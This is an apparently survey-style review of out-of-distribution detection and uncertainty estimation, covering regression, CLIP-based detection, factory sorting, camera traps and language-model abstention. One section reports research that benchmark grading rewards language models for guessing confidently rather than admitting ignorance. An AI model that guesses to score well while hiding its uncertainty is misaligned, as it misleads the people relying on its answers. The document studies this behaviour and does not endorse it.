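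Fishkov and colleagues show that changing how a network parameterises a Gaussian can change its predictions away from the training data. They fitted a small ReLU network to noisy points along a sine curve. When the network output μ and σ² directly, the mean continued in a straight line outside the data while the variance collapsed, so the network was most certain far from the data. They then had the same kind of network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which describe the same Gaussian, and both the mean and the variance stayed roughly constant outside the data. In the image networks that Kang and colleagues tested, by contrast, the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar pictures, and none of these behaviours follows from the loss.

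The loss also has a weakness on familiar data. Its gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ². For an error of 6 kg, this is 1.5 when σ is 2 kg but only 0.015 when σ is 20 kg. Once the network predicts a high noise level for an example, training hardly corrects the predicted mean. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as systematic neglect of poorly fitted regions, and point to versions of the loss that reweight the examples to correct it.

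An ensemble's total variance is the average of its members' variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which represents epistemic uncertainty. If two networks estimate the ostrich at 30 kg and 60 kg, each with a σ of 5 kg, the aleatoric part is 25 and the epistemic part is 225. If both estimate 30 kg, the epistemic part is zero, just as it is when two classifiers agree on "dog".

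*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single network can't learn to report the epistemic part of its uncertainty without further assumptions or data. Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common dog breeds that weigh 10 kg and 30 kg, and the scale used for the labels has a standard error of 2 kg. A calibrated network predicts a mean of 20 kg and a variance of 104 kg² for every such dog. Of this variance, 4 kg² comes from the scale and 100 kg² from confusing the breeds, which a better network would remove. If each dog is weighed only once, training can't separate these two parts.

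With two independent weighings per dog, the network can estimate the epistemic part of its uncertainty. It learns to predict both weighings, and receives the first as an extra input before predicting the second. If the first is 11 kg, the network should predict about 10 kg for the second rather than 20. Foglia and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated network, the covariance between the two predicted weighings, here 100, equals the epistemic part. Laboratories often repeat measurements, but most image collections have only one label per picture. The proof also covers only confusion among inputs from the training distribution. It guarantees nothing about inputs from outside that distribution, such as ostriches, because they do not enter the averages that define calibration.

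### Prediction intervals under shift

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) is the most thorough test of these methods on images. It introduces eight datasets in which the test images differ from the training images.

Two of the eight are synthetic. In one, the network counts cells in artificial microscope images. The training images contain roughly 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. In the other it estimates the angle of a chair, with the middle third of the angles missing from training. The other six use real images:

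- The wealth of a region, from satellite images of African countries that were not in the training set.
- The volume of the heart's left ventricle, with contracted hearts in training and filled ones in the test.
- The area of a brain tumour, where a random split of the scans leaves little shift.
- The area of a skin lesion, with Austrian training images and Australian test images.
- The area of cell nuclei in tissue samples from other institutions.
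- The area of buildings in aerial photos, with two American cities in training and rural Austria in the test.

Gustafsson and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks and compared five ways of producing a 90% interval. Conformal prediction puts the same margin around every prediction. Quantile regression predicts the two ends of the interval directly. A plain ensemble bases its margin on the disagreement among five ordinary networks, a Gaussian network uses the variance it predicts, and a Gaussian ensemble uses both. The researchers then adjusted each method until its intervals contained the true value for exactly 90% of a validation set from the same source as the training data. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the interval still contained the true value.

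| Task | Conformal | Quantile | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Chairs, no shift | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Cells, low and high counts unseen | 55 | 52 | 50 | 54 | 59 |
| Chairs, middle angles unseen | 66 | 70 | 75 | 69 | 73 |
| Wealth | 87 | 82 | 87 | 84 | 87 |
| Heart volume | 60 | 71 | 71 | 73 | 80 |
| Brain tumour | 89 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
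| Skin lesion | 71 | 72 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei | 84 | 68 | 81 | 59 | 55 |
| Buildings | 64 | 76 | 77 | 70 | 81 |

Without a distribution shift, the intervals from all five methods contained the true value almost exactly as often as they should. Under a shift, every method's intervals contained it too rarely on every dataset, including those from conformal prediction, whose guarantee requires exchangeable data. Results were similar for 80% and 95% intervals. Coverage fell with each step as the researchers widened the range of cell counts.

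The overall figures for cells overstate coverage on unseen counts, because about half of the test images have counts in the range seen in training. If the Gaussian network's intervals still cover 90% of those images, an overall coverage of 54% means they cover only about a fifth of the images with unseen counts.

Gaussian ensembles did best on four of the eight datasets but worst on cell nuclei. On that dataset, their intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones for the validation images (1,109 pixels against 994) but contained the true value far less often for the test images. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this result, but the networks probably assigned narrow intervals to many of the test images.

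### Declining to answer

They also had networks abstain when a score exceeded a threshold, set to accept 95% of the validation images. One score was the predicted variance, and another was the disagreement among the ensemble's means. A third measured how rare an image's features were among the training images, using a mixture of four Gaussians fitted to the training features. The synthetic datasets show which scores detect an unseen range, because the share of unseen values is known. An ideal score would accept about 48% of the cell images and 63% of the chair images.

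| Values missing from training | Accepted by predicted variance | Accepted by ensemble disagreement | Accepted by feature rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high cell counts | 69% | 75% | 54% |
| Middle cell counts | 97% | 91% | 49% |
| Low and high chair angles | 92% | 77% | 66% |
| Middle chair angles | 98% | 77% | 65% |

When the middle counts were missing from training, selection by predicted variance accepted a larger share of the test images than of the familiar ones, although about half of the test images had counts that were absent from training. This would be expected if training leaves the variance at those counts undetermined. Ensemble disagreement detected some of the unfamiliar chair images but few of the unfamiliar cell images. Selection by feature rarity came close to the ideal, and coverage among the accepted images returned to about 90%.

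On real images this success mostly disappeared. For heart volume, feature rarity rejected 29% of the test images, but coverage among the rest rose only from 73% to 75%. For buildings it rejected 35%, and coverage rose from 70% to 77%. The researchers suggest that real images may need a better model of the features. Another possibility is that unusual features in real images are often unrelated to the quantity being estimated. In the synthetic images little changes except the count or angle, so an unusual feature nearly always means an unusual count or angle.

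Feature rarity still consistently beat predicted variance, so a comparison that only ranked the methods would have made feature rarity look successful. Measuring coverage helps avoid this problem because coverage has an absolute target.

Andrey Malinin and colleagues built an earlier benchmark, *Shifts* (2021), from industrial data on weather prediction, machine translation and the motion of vehicles around a self-driving car, because most previous work had used small regression tasks or image classification. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) extended it. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that the original *Shifts* evaluated only ensemble-based methods on its two regression tasks and did not check their calibration. Their own study tested other methods and checked calibration, but only on images, not on weather or traffic data.

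### New measures of disagreement

Since 2025, researchers have also proposed new ways to turn an ensemble's predictions into one number. Fishkov and colleagues start from proper scoring rules, each of which gives its own version of the epistemic and aleatoric parts of uncertainty. As in the regret task, the epistemic part is the expected loss that a perfect predictor would have avoided, and the rest is aleatoric.

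Suppose two networks estimate a dog's weight at 20 kg and 30 kg. Under squared error, the epistemic part is twice the variance of the means, or 50, regardless of the standard deviation (σ) each network predicts. Under the logarithmic score, it is 6.25 if both networks predict a σ of 2 kg, but only 0.25 if both predict 10 kg. The logarithmic version measures disagreement relative to the predicted σ, so any error in σ also affects the epistemic part.

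To test detection, the researchers tiled four handwritten digits into one image and trained ensembles of ten networks to output the four-digit number. They then replaced some or all of the tiles. The table gives AUROCs under the logarithmic score.

| Replacement | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|
| All four tiles, by photos from CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.830 |
| All four tiles, by house numbers | 0.980 | 0.919 |
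| All four tiles, by clothing | 0.974 | 0.804 |
| Thousands digit, by a letter | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Hundreds digit, by a letter | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Tens digit, by a letter | 0.595 | 0.534 |
| Units digit, by a letter | 0.581 | 0.528 |

The epistemic part was better throughout, which is consistent with the theory. The choice of scoring rule mattered much less, with the four rules giving AUROCs between 0.816 and 0.827 when averaged over all the replacements. Total uncertainty was more reliable for deciding which predictions to discard as inaccurate, so the best score depends on the task in regression too.

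In the lower rows, the ensemble's uncertainty depends on where a letter appears, an effect with no clear counterpart in classification. A letter is equally foreign in any position, but the uncertainty rises sharply only when it is in the thousands place, where misreading it can change the answer by thousands. In the units place, misreading it can change the answer by at most nine. Overlooking that letter does little harm if the user needs only an approximate number, but it is a failure if the user is checking whether a form is filled in correctly. The house numbers show the reverse problem, because they also contain digits, yet the ensemble is about as uncertain on them as on clothing.

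Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, generalise the idea with kernel scores, in which the user chooses a function, the kernel, that compares two possible outputs. If the kernel uses the distance between them, two networks certain of 20 kg and 60 kg disagree by 40, and two certain of 20 kg and 200 kg disagree by 180. Squared distance would make the second disagreement about 20 times larger than the first, while a kernel that levels off at large distances would give them almost the same value. Bülte and colleagues prove how such properties of the kernel carry over to the uncertainty measure, including its response to OOD inputs. In experiments that include whole maps or curves as outputs, they find the measures effective for OOD detection, but no single kernel suits every task because each involves different trade-offs.

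*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* argues against using variance and other measures based on scoring rules when a prediction has several peaks. If a blurred photo shows either a 5 kg dog or a 40 kg dog, and the network's prediction is precise to within half a kilogram in each case, the standard deviation is 17.5 kg around a mean that fits neither dog. The paper instead proposes measuring the total length of the region that contains the most probable values. For a 68% region this is about 2 kg, compared with 35 kg for the interval within one standard deviation of the mean. This describes ambiguity better, but it doesn't make the network's peaks more trustworthy for an animal it was never trained on, such as an ostrich.

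### Unknown objects in a scene

Gustafsson and colleagues took four of their datasets from segmentation collections, but their networks predict only an area. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, and whatever is new to it usually fills a small part of an otherwise familiar image.

A segmentation network whose labels include "road", "vegetation", "car" and "person" but no animals must give one of these labels to every pixel of a deer on a road. If it labels most of them "person", the label is wrong but still marks an obstacle, so a car would brake. If it labels most of them "road", the deer disappears into its surroundings and the car would drive on. The two wrong answers the cat-and-dog classifier could give for the ostrich did not differ in their consequences.

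All the scores for classifiers can be computed pixel by pixel, but precision, the share of flagged pixels that really belong to an unfamiliar class, is then more informative than AUROC. Suppose an image has two million pixels, and a deer, which the network was never trained on, covers 4,000 of them. A detector that flags every deer pixel and only 5% of the others has an excellent AUROC, but it also flags 99,800 familiar pixels, so under 4% of the flagged pixels belong to the deer. Many of the false alarms are likely to lie along the outlines of familiar objects, where a network is rightly unsure which of two classes a pixel belongs to.

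Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, can also miss an unfamiliar object entirely. They evaluate many candidate boxes and discard those that contain nothing of interest, often by assigning them to a "background" class. During training, background normally means everything the annotators did not mark. If deer appear unmarked in the training photos, the network learns to ignore them. Even if none appear, the network may label a deer as background because it looks more like the background than like any listed object. That label is formally correct, since deer are not on the list, but the detector outputs no box and so no confidence to check.

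An evaluation restricted to the boxes a detector outputs would miss the objects that get no box. Suppose that of 100 deer, 60 get no box and 40 get a box labelled "horse" or "dog", and that an OOD score rejects 36 of the 40. The score rejects 90% of the deer it receives, but the whole system flags only 36 of the 100 as unknown. Both kinds of error follow from how such networks are trained, and how often they occur depends on the network and the scene.

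### How far the findings from classification carry over

The warnings from classification carry over well. Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration under shift, ensembles help without solving the problem, and networks can agree even when their predictions are unreliable, in regression as in classification. It is less clear whether the more encouraging results carry over. In classification, large pretrained networks with feature-based scores detect many unseen classes, but Gustafsson and colleagues tested regression with one modest architecture on images of 64 by 64 pixels and left stronger networks to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether better features would close the gap on real images, or whether more accurate regression networks are also better at detecting new inputs.

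In regression, rejecting unfamiliar inputs can also discard correct answers. A classifier that rejects an input from an unseen class loses no correct answers, because every label it could have given was wrong. On the heart images, however, the Gaussian network's intervals still contained the true value for 73% of the test set, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar hearts would discard far more correct intervals than wrong ones.

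## Experiments with large pretrained vision and language models

A network trained only on cats and dogs has no label for ostriches and has never been trained on images of them. A model pretrained on web data may have trained on ostriches even when they are not among its labels. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learnt from 400 million images paired with text, and its users supply the labels. If they type only "cat" and "dog", CLIP has no correct label for an ostrich. But it has almost certainly trained on captioned photos of ostriches, and would probably choose "ostrich" if someone added it.

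*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD by the list of labels, not by the pretraining data. The table gives an example of each combination for a list with only "cat" and "dog".

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining | Ordinary photo of a dog | Ordinary photo of an ostrich |
| Rare or absent in pretraining | Thermal image of a dog | Microscope image of a rare mineral |

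Under this definition, a detector should accept both dog pictures and reject the other two, no matter how familiar the ostrich is. The rows are harder to determine than the columns because OpenAI has not published the training images.

### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each outputs a vector, and training makes the vectors of an image and its matching text point in similar directions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's vector with that of a short text for each label, such as "this is a photo of a dog". It computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and chooses the label with the highest similarity.

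Detection with CLIP is called zero-shot if it uses no images of the listed classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* traces it to 2021 work by Fort and colleagues, who also gave CLIP the names of possible new classes. Ming and colleagues' score, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the names on the list:

MCM = max exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity to label i, and τ is a temperature, set to 1. Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat". Its score is 0.520. An ostrich photo with similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 scores 0.502. Both scores are close to the minimum of 0.5, but detection depends only on their order, so a threshold of 0.51 accepts the dog and rejects the ostrich.

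Like ordinary softmax, MCM depends only on the differences between similarities, not on how high they are. An ostrich with similarities of 0.18 and 0.10 also scores 0.520, although it matches both labels worse than the dog does. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) calls the highest similarity the level and its lead over the average similarity the sharpness, and shows that MCM is almost exactly a measure of sharpness.

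Ignoring the overall level of the similarities and using only their relative sizes can still help. When Ming and colleagues used the highest similarity alone on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average FPR@95 rose from 43% to 69%. An image from an unlisted class tends to match all the labels about equally well, whereas an image from a listed class matches its own label clearly better than the others, even if its highest similarity is no greater.

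### Near and far classes

CLIP can separate closely related classes when it is given a short list of class names. Ming and colleagues gave it the names of ten ImageNet classes and tested it on pictures from twenty similar classes, such as wolves when "dog" was on the list. Their detection method, MCM, mistook only 5% of these pictures for members of the ten listed classes.

Detecting unseen classes is harder when the list of known classes is longer. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) ran MCM on the OpenOOD test sets. The table compares MCM's AUROC with that of plain confidence from a ResNet trained on the listed classes.

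| Listed classes | CLIP with MCM, near / far | Trained ResNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 / 0.791 | 0.803 / 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.846 / 0.969 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| ImageNet | 0.689 / 0.913 | 0.760 / 0.852 |

CLIP does better on far classes in every row, but on near classes it falls behind in two of the three. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet have the same OOD pictures, so the drop from 0.846 to 0.689 probably comes mostly from the extra 800 names, any of which may happen to fit a new picture. A larger CLIP raised the ImageNet near figure only to 0.733. (Familiar objects in the near test sets lower the results in both columns.)

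De la Jara and colleagues repeated the test with two newer models of the same type, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core. With ImageNet's labels, MCM accepted 80% of NINCO's new classes using CLIP, 66% using SigLIP 2 and 71% using PE-Core. EVA02-L, the large trained classifier from the earlier benchmark checks, accepted about 17% with its best detector.

They also averaged the FPR@95 over 13 sets of listed classes, including birds, food, textures and satellite images.

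| Model | MCM, near / far | Highest similarity, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58% / 39% | 43% / 40% |
| SigLIP 2 | 53% / 43% | 37% / 27% |
| PE-Core | 47% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

Here the highest similarity usually works better than MCM, the reverse of the ImageNet result. For a list of 200 bird species, for example, the level of similarity separates birds from other pictures almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. Each of the seven detectors in the study accepted more than 80% of the OOD pictures on at least one dataset. Some of these tests reuse the same OOD pictures for many class lists without removing every overlapping class, so the averages are better for comparing detectors than for estimating how often they miss a new class.

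Their own method rejects an image if its original score, level or sharpness is unusually low compared with those of familiar images. With CLIP, it reduced MCM's average FPR@95 over five benchmark tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, but with SigLIP 2 it worsened results on both ImageNet tasks.

Another approach uses CLIP's ability to often recognise things that are not on the list. CLIP's own classification multiplies every similarity by 100 before the softmax, which gives a 73% probability of "dog" for the first ostrich above. Adding the word "ostrich" to the list, with a similarity of 0.30, lowers the probability of "dog" to about 0.01%. NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds thousands of dictionary words unlike the listed ones, so it doesn't need to know the new classes in advance.

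De la Jara and colleagues found that, compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered the FPR@95 by 13 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38 on handwritten digits. About nine in ten of the words NegLabel chose were the same for all three datasets, so it hardly adapts to the list of known class names. Extra words can help only if they cover the new classes and CLIP can match the pictures to them.

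### Satellite images and almonds

CLIP does much worse when the listed classes are unfamiliar. On satellite images of different kinds of land, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 70% accuracy for CLIP and 99.8% for a small trained ResNet. When they used confidence to detect held-out kinds of land, the AUROC was 0.725 for CLIP and 0.949 for the ResNet.

The two types of model make partly different mistakes, so combining them can help. The researchers averaged the predictions of CLIP, a trained ResNet and a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features. On NINCO, the average had an AUROC of 0.822, while each of the three alone scored below 0.78.

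*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides a harder test. Its dataset has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, photographed as they fell through an industrial sorting machine in front of a blue light. Most are foods, and the rest include glass, stones and cigarette butts. In the CLIP experiment, the familiar classes were seven almond products. The table gives the FPR@95 for four groups of OOD images.

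| Detector | Other foods (near) | Non-food objects (far) | Photos from public datasets | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MCM | 96.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| CLIP, GL-MCM | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| CLIP, GalLop | 89.9% | 90.7% | 97.9% | 66.4% |
| Small ConvNeXt, confidence | 83.5% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| Small ConvNeXt, GRAM | 35.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Larger ConvNeXt, ViM | 23.4% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

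Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed GL-MCM for pictures with several objects. It adds a score for separate parts of the image. GalLop also learns from 16 images of the familiar classes. The ConvNeXt networks were trained on the almond images. GRAM checks whether the features in several layers vary together as they did in training.

The CLIP detectors were worse than the best specialised ones in every column, though GalLop beat the small ConvNeXt's plain confidence on synthetic images. MCM was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.437 for other foods and 0.096 for synthetic images, such as plain colours and noise. It nearly always ranked the synthetic images as more familiar than real almonds.

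This probably happened because the almond pictures were the ones unfamiliar to CLIP. With standard prompts, CLIP classified only 20% of them correctly, while random guessing among the seven classes would get about 14%. Better class descriptions raised its accuracy to 35%, compared with 95.5% for a trained ResNet. If CLIP doesn't match a picture of a real almond product much better to its own label than to the others, MCM gives the picture a low score, and a plain red square may score higher by chance.

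Krumpl and colleagues conclude that CLIP and similar models can't be a universal solution to OOD detection. Their CLIP results come from one task and one size of CLIP, but the satellite tests by De la Jara and colleagues suggest the problem isn't limited to that task or model size. In those tests, MCM accepted about 99% of OOD pictures with each of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. Using the highest similarity instead reduced this to 57%, 49% and 37%.

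Pretraining does not in itself make a model worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. The larger ConvNeXt in the table was pretrained on ImageNet photos before it learnt the almond classes, and it had the lowest error on other foods. But even the specialised detectors would be risky in a factory. On a ResNet, GRAM accepted 58% of cigarette butts as almond products. A factory would also object to the 5% of good almonds discarded at this setting. When Krumpl and colleagues raised the share of familiar items accepted to 99%, GRAM's error on near classes, averaged over four tasks and two networks, rose from 36% to 55%.

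### Multimodal models offered no right option

Newer multimodal models write text about a picture, so they could answer "ostrich" even if the question mentions only cats and dogs. Researchers remove the correct option from multiple-choice questions to test whether these models will say that none of the remaining options is right.

*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, 30% of which had "none of the above" as the right answer. When the other options for these questions were classes from the same dataset, the models chose a wrong class 32–60% of the time, and five of the eight did so more often than they chose "none of the above".

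The models rejected the list more often when its options were less plausible, even when it contained the right answer. A model can therefore score well on questions without a right option by rejecting odd-looking lists. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that two models correctly chose "none of the above" for nearly 100% of dog pictures when the wrong options came from unrelated domains, but their performance collapsed on harder questions. The near-perfect dog scores are less impressive given the agricultural results, although every model in the agricultural study rejected the list more often when the right answer was missing than when it was present.

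*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions about videos and found that models often missed its absence even when they knew the answer. Their confidence stayed near its usual level, and they gave most of the probability to the wrong options instead of to "none of the above". They did even worse when they had to write the objection themselves. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, nearly all of them noticed it in about 0% of cases.

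That last figure partly measures how well the model follows instructions, because a model told to pick A, B or C may pick the closest answer even if it would reject all three when allowed to. The results with an explicit "none of the above" option are better evidence because they let the model do so.

### Known and unknown names

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a class it was never trained on is a question about a person or thing its training data did not cover. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), looked for a signal of such gaps inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about films, songs, cities and basketball players, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

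They then examined the models' features with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Oh and colleagues later applied to a vision transformer. Across all four kinds of entity, some entries were active for known names and others for unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" entry could make the chat model decline questions about known names, and strengthening a "known" entry could make it invent facts about unknown ones, so these entries affect the model's answers. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training used a signal the base model already had.

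*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

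This default resembles the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, in which a new class is detectable because familiar features are missing. Familiar features can mislead both. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his familiar name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. Similarly, a classifier might label a fox "dog" because of its ears and fur.

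Both studies show that the signal can control a model's answer, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues tested fairly small models on four kinds of names, and the Anthropic team traced selected examples.

### Tests of abstention, and the reward for guessing

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced AbstentionBench in 2025 to measure how often language models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing information and similar problems. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Llama 3.1. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

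Many of these questions are impossible for anyone to answer, such as a maths problem that leaves out information needed to solve it. They test whether a model notices a defective question more than whether it recognises a gap in its own knowledge. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual grading encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while declining scores 0. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, so the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 points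 on average and declining is better. Kang and colleagues used the same rewards for image classifiers that could decline.

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but with the 4-point penalty it would score −276 on 100 questions, compared with −82 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy can therefore favour the model that guesses more. This comparison doesn't establish that grading caused the guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, a 2026 study of text-only models, examines the question more directly by removing the correct option and including penalties in the framing of the task.

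### How far the comparison with unseen classes goes

Like a classifier, a language model ends in a softmax over a fixed list, but its list contains fragments of text that can spell "ostrich" or "I don't know". A language model that invents a fact about Michael Batkin could therefore have produced a correct response, unlike a cat-and-dog classifier shown an ostrich. Rewarding different responses in training may fix some of the language model's errors, but the classifier first needs another output or a detector.

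In its ordinary condition, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* requires the model to reply with the letter of one of the options. If none of the options is right, a model that obeys must still choose one, like a classifier given an input from a class it was never trained on.

An unknown name is harder than an unseen class in another respect. A photo of an ostrich shows a long neck and two legs, so a network with better features can distinguish it from a dog, whereas the name Michael Batkin contains no information about his birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that this limits a base model, one that has only learnt to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Better features wouldn't prevent these errors, so the model would have to detect that it lacks the fact and decline to answer.

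## Field studies of unseen species and unfamiliar medical images

A field camera that runs for long enough will photograph something its classifier was never trained on, because animals migrate into an area or return to it after a long absence, and most insect species have no scientific name yet. Ecologists therefore can't choose which classes will be new, as researchers do in a laboratory test.

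### How a camera trap names an animal

A camera trap takes a picture when something moves in front of it. In many current systems, a detector then draws a box around each animal, and a classifier labels the animal inside it. MegaDetector, a widely used detector, learnt from millions of pictures to detect animals of any kind, so it can find one that the classifier has no label for.

An unseen species can go unnoticed at either step. If the detector draws no box, the software treats the picture as empty. If it draws one, the classifier assigns a name from its list, and the error stays hidden unless a rule sets the picture aside. One such rule sends low-confidence pictures to a person. Another replaces an uncertain species name with a coarser label, such as a genus or family. Google's SpeciesNet, which has more than 2,000 labels, does this. A coarser label can be correct even for an unseen species,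 as "bird" would be for the ostrich if the list included that label.

### New places, known species

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four systems on 31,131 camera-trap pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best, DeepFaune-SSA, pairs MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 kinds of African animal. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of pictures. SpeciesNet did so in 53.0%, and the other two systems, which find and name animals in a single step, did so in about 55%.

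The pictures were out-of-distribution because the cameras and landscapes were new, though the species were not. Fergus selected pictures whose labels matched one of the 33 kinds, so the 90.1% measures the system's performance under covariate shift, not its response to kinds outside those 33.

The one small exception is a set of 3,453 further pictures labelled only as a close relative of a trained species (a vervet monkey, a Cape porcupine or an unspecified jackal). Fergus counted the trained species' name as correct for these, and the published accuracies imply that the system gave that name to about 92% of them. So it usually called a vervet monkey a tantalus monkey, as one would expect if a network labels an unseen animal by the features it shares with a known one. The mistake matters little here, but the same behaviour would hide a newly arrived species that resembles a resident one.

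SpeciesNet's low score depends on the scoring rule. It gave a species name for only 57% of pictures, and 93.6% of those names were right. It gave a correct but coarser label for another 31.7%, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because a ranger who has asked for alerts about buffalo would not get one. If any correct label counts, SpeciesNet was right about 85% of the time. The comparison doesn't test whether SpeciesNet answers "bovidae family" for an antelope missing from the list, which would be the ideal answer. Some of its coarser labels were wrong, such as the deer family for an African antelope.

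The two single-step systems found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures, compared with 1.6% for DeepFaune-SSA. They had trained on these species, so they could well miss even more animals from a species they hadn't trained on.

### Leopards and wild dogs in Gorongosa

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, tested a rule for choosing which pictures people should review, using pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They trained a ResNet-50 on 26 categories, then fine-tuned it with pictures from 14 rare categories so that unfamiliar animals would get a high energy score. A person labels any picture that scores above a threshold, and the rest keep the network's label.

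The rule flagged 90.1% of new pictures from the 14 rare categories, while plain confidence flagged 59.3%. But fine-tuning had already used other pictures from those categories, so the categories were not really unseen. A second batch gives a fairer figure because it contained 15 categories that were not used in training or fine-tuning. The rule flagged 75.7% of those pictures and accepted the rest as belonging to other categories.

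Miao and colleagues then retrained the network on 41 categories, using both the human labels and the accepted ones. The accepted labels included wrong names for the new animals, but the procedure revises these labels during training and may have corrected some. The updated network averaged 68.1% accuracy on the 15 new categories, so a network can learn previously unseen classes with the help of human review.

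They also ran the system on 623,333 later pictures from the same cameras. It flagged 21.3% of them, or about 133,000. They estimate that one expert needs 200 working days to go through a million pictures, so checking only the flagged ones would take about 27 days instead of 125. In the meantime, leopards had recolonised the park unaided, and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs. The system flagged 4 of 5 leopard pictures and 20 of 24 wild dog pictures.

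With only 29 pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. The cameras also take pictures in pairs, so there were fewer than 29 independent cases. Whether such a rate is good enough depends on the purpose. One flagged picture can show that leopards are back, but a count of leopards would be too low, and the missing ones would appear in the records as other animals.

A reviewer cannot tell from a flag alone whether an animal is new to the model. Of the roughly 133,000 flagged pictures, only 24 showed leopards or wild dogs, or about one in 5,500. Most flagged pictures probably showed familiar animals in the dark, far away or partly out of the frame.

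### Insect traps

Insect traps photograph far more individuals, often hundreds in one picture. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (Jain, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) describes traps that attract moths to a screen with ultraviolet light. Other insects also come to the light, so the software needs three steps instead of two. It draws a box around each insect, separates moths from other insects, and passes the moths to a classifier trained only on moth species.

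The middle step works like the extra "neither" class considered earlier for the cat-and-dog classifier, with 350,000 pictures of flies, beetles, spiders and other non-moths as training examples. On photos taken by people, it was right 97.8% of the time. On pictures from traps in five countries, it kept 95% of the moths, but only 68% of the insects it passed on were moths. By these figures, about 6,200 of the 37,105 non-moths got through, and the species classifier has to give each of them the name of a moth. Many of these non-moths were tiny and blurred. Among insects more than 150 pixels across, 90% of those passed on were moths.

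The traps also happened to catch 16 moth species that were not on the regional lists used for training. Jain and colleagues removed these unseen classes before measuring accuracy, which is reasonable in a test of how well a classifier names known species. The best accuracies on trap pictures, about 77% in northeastern North America and 83% in western Europe, therefore exclude pictures for which any species the classifier named would have been wrong.

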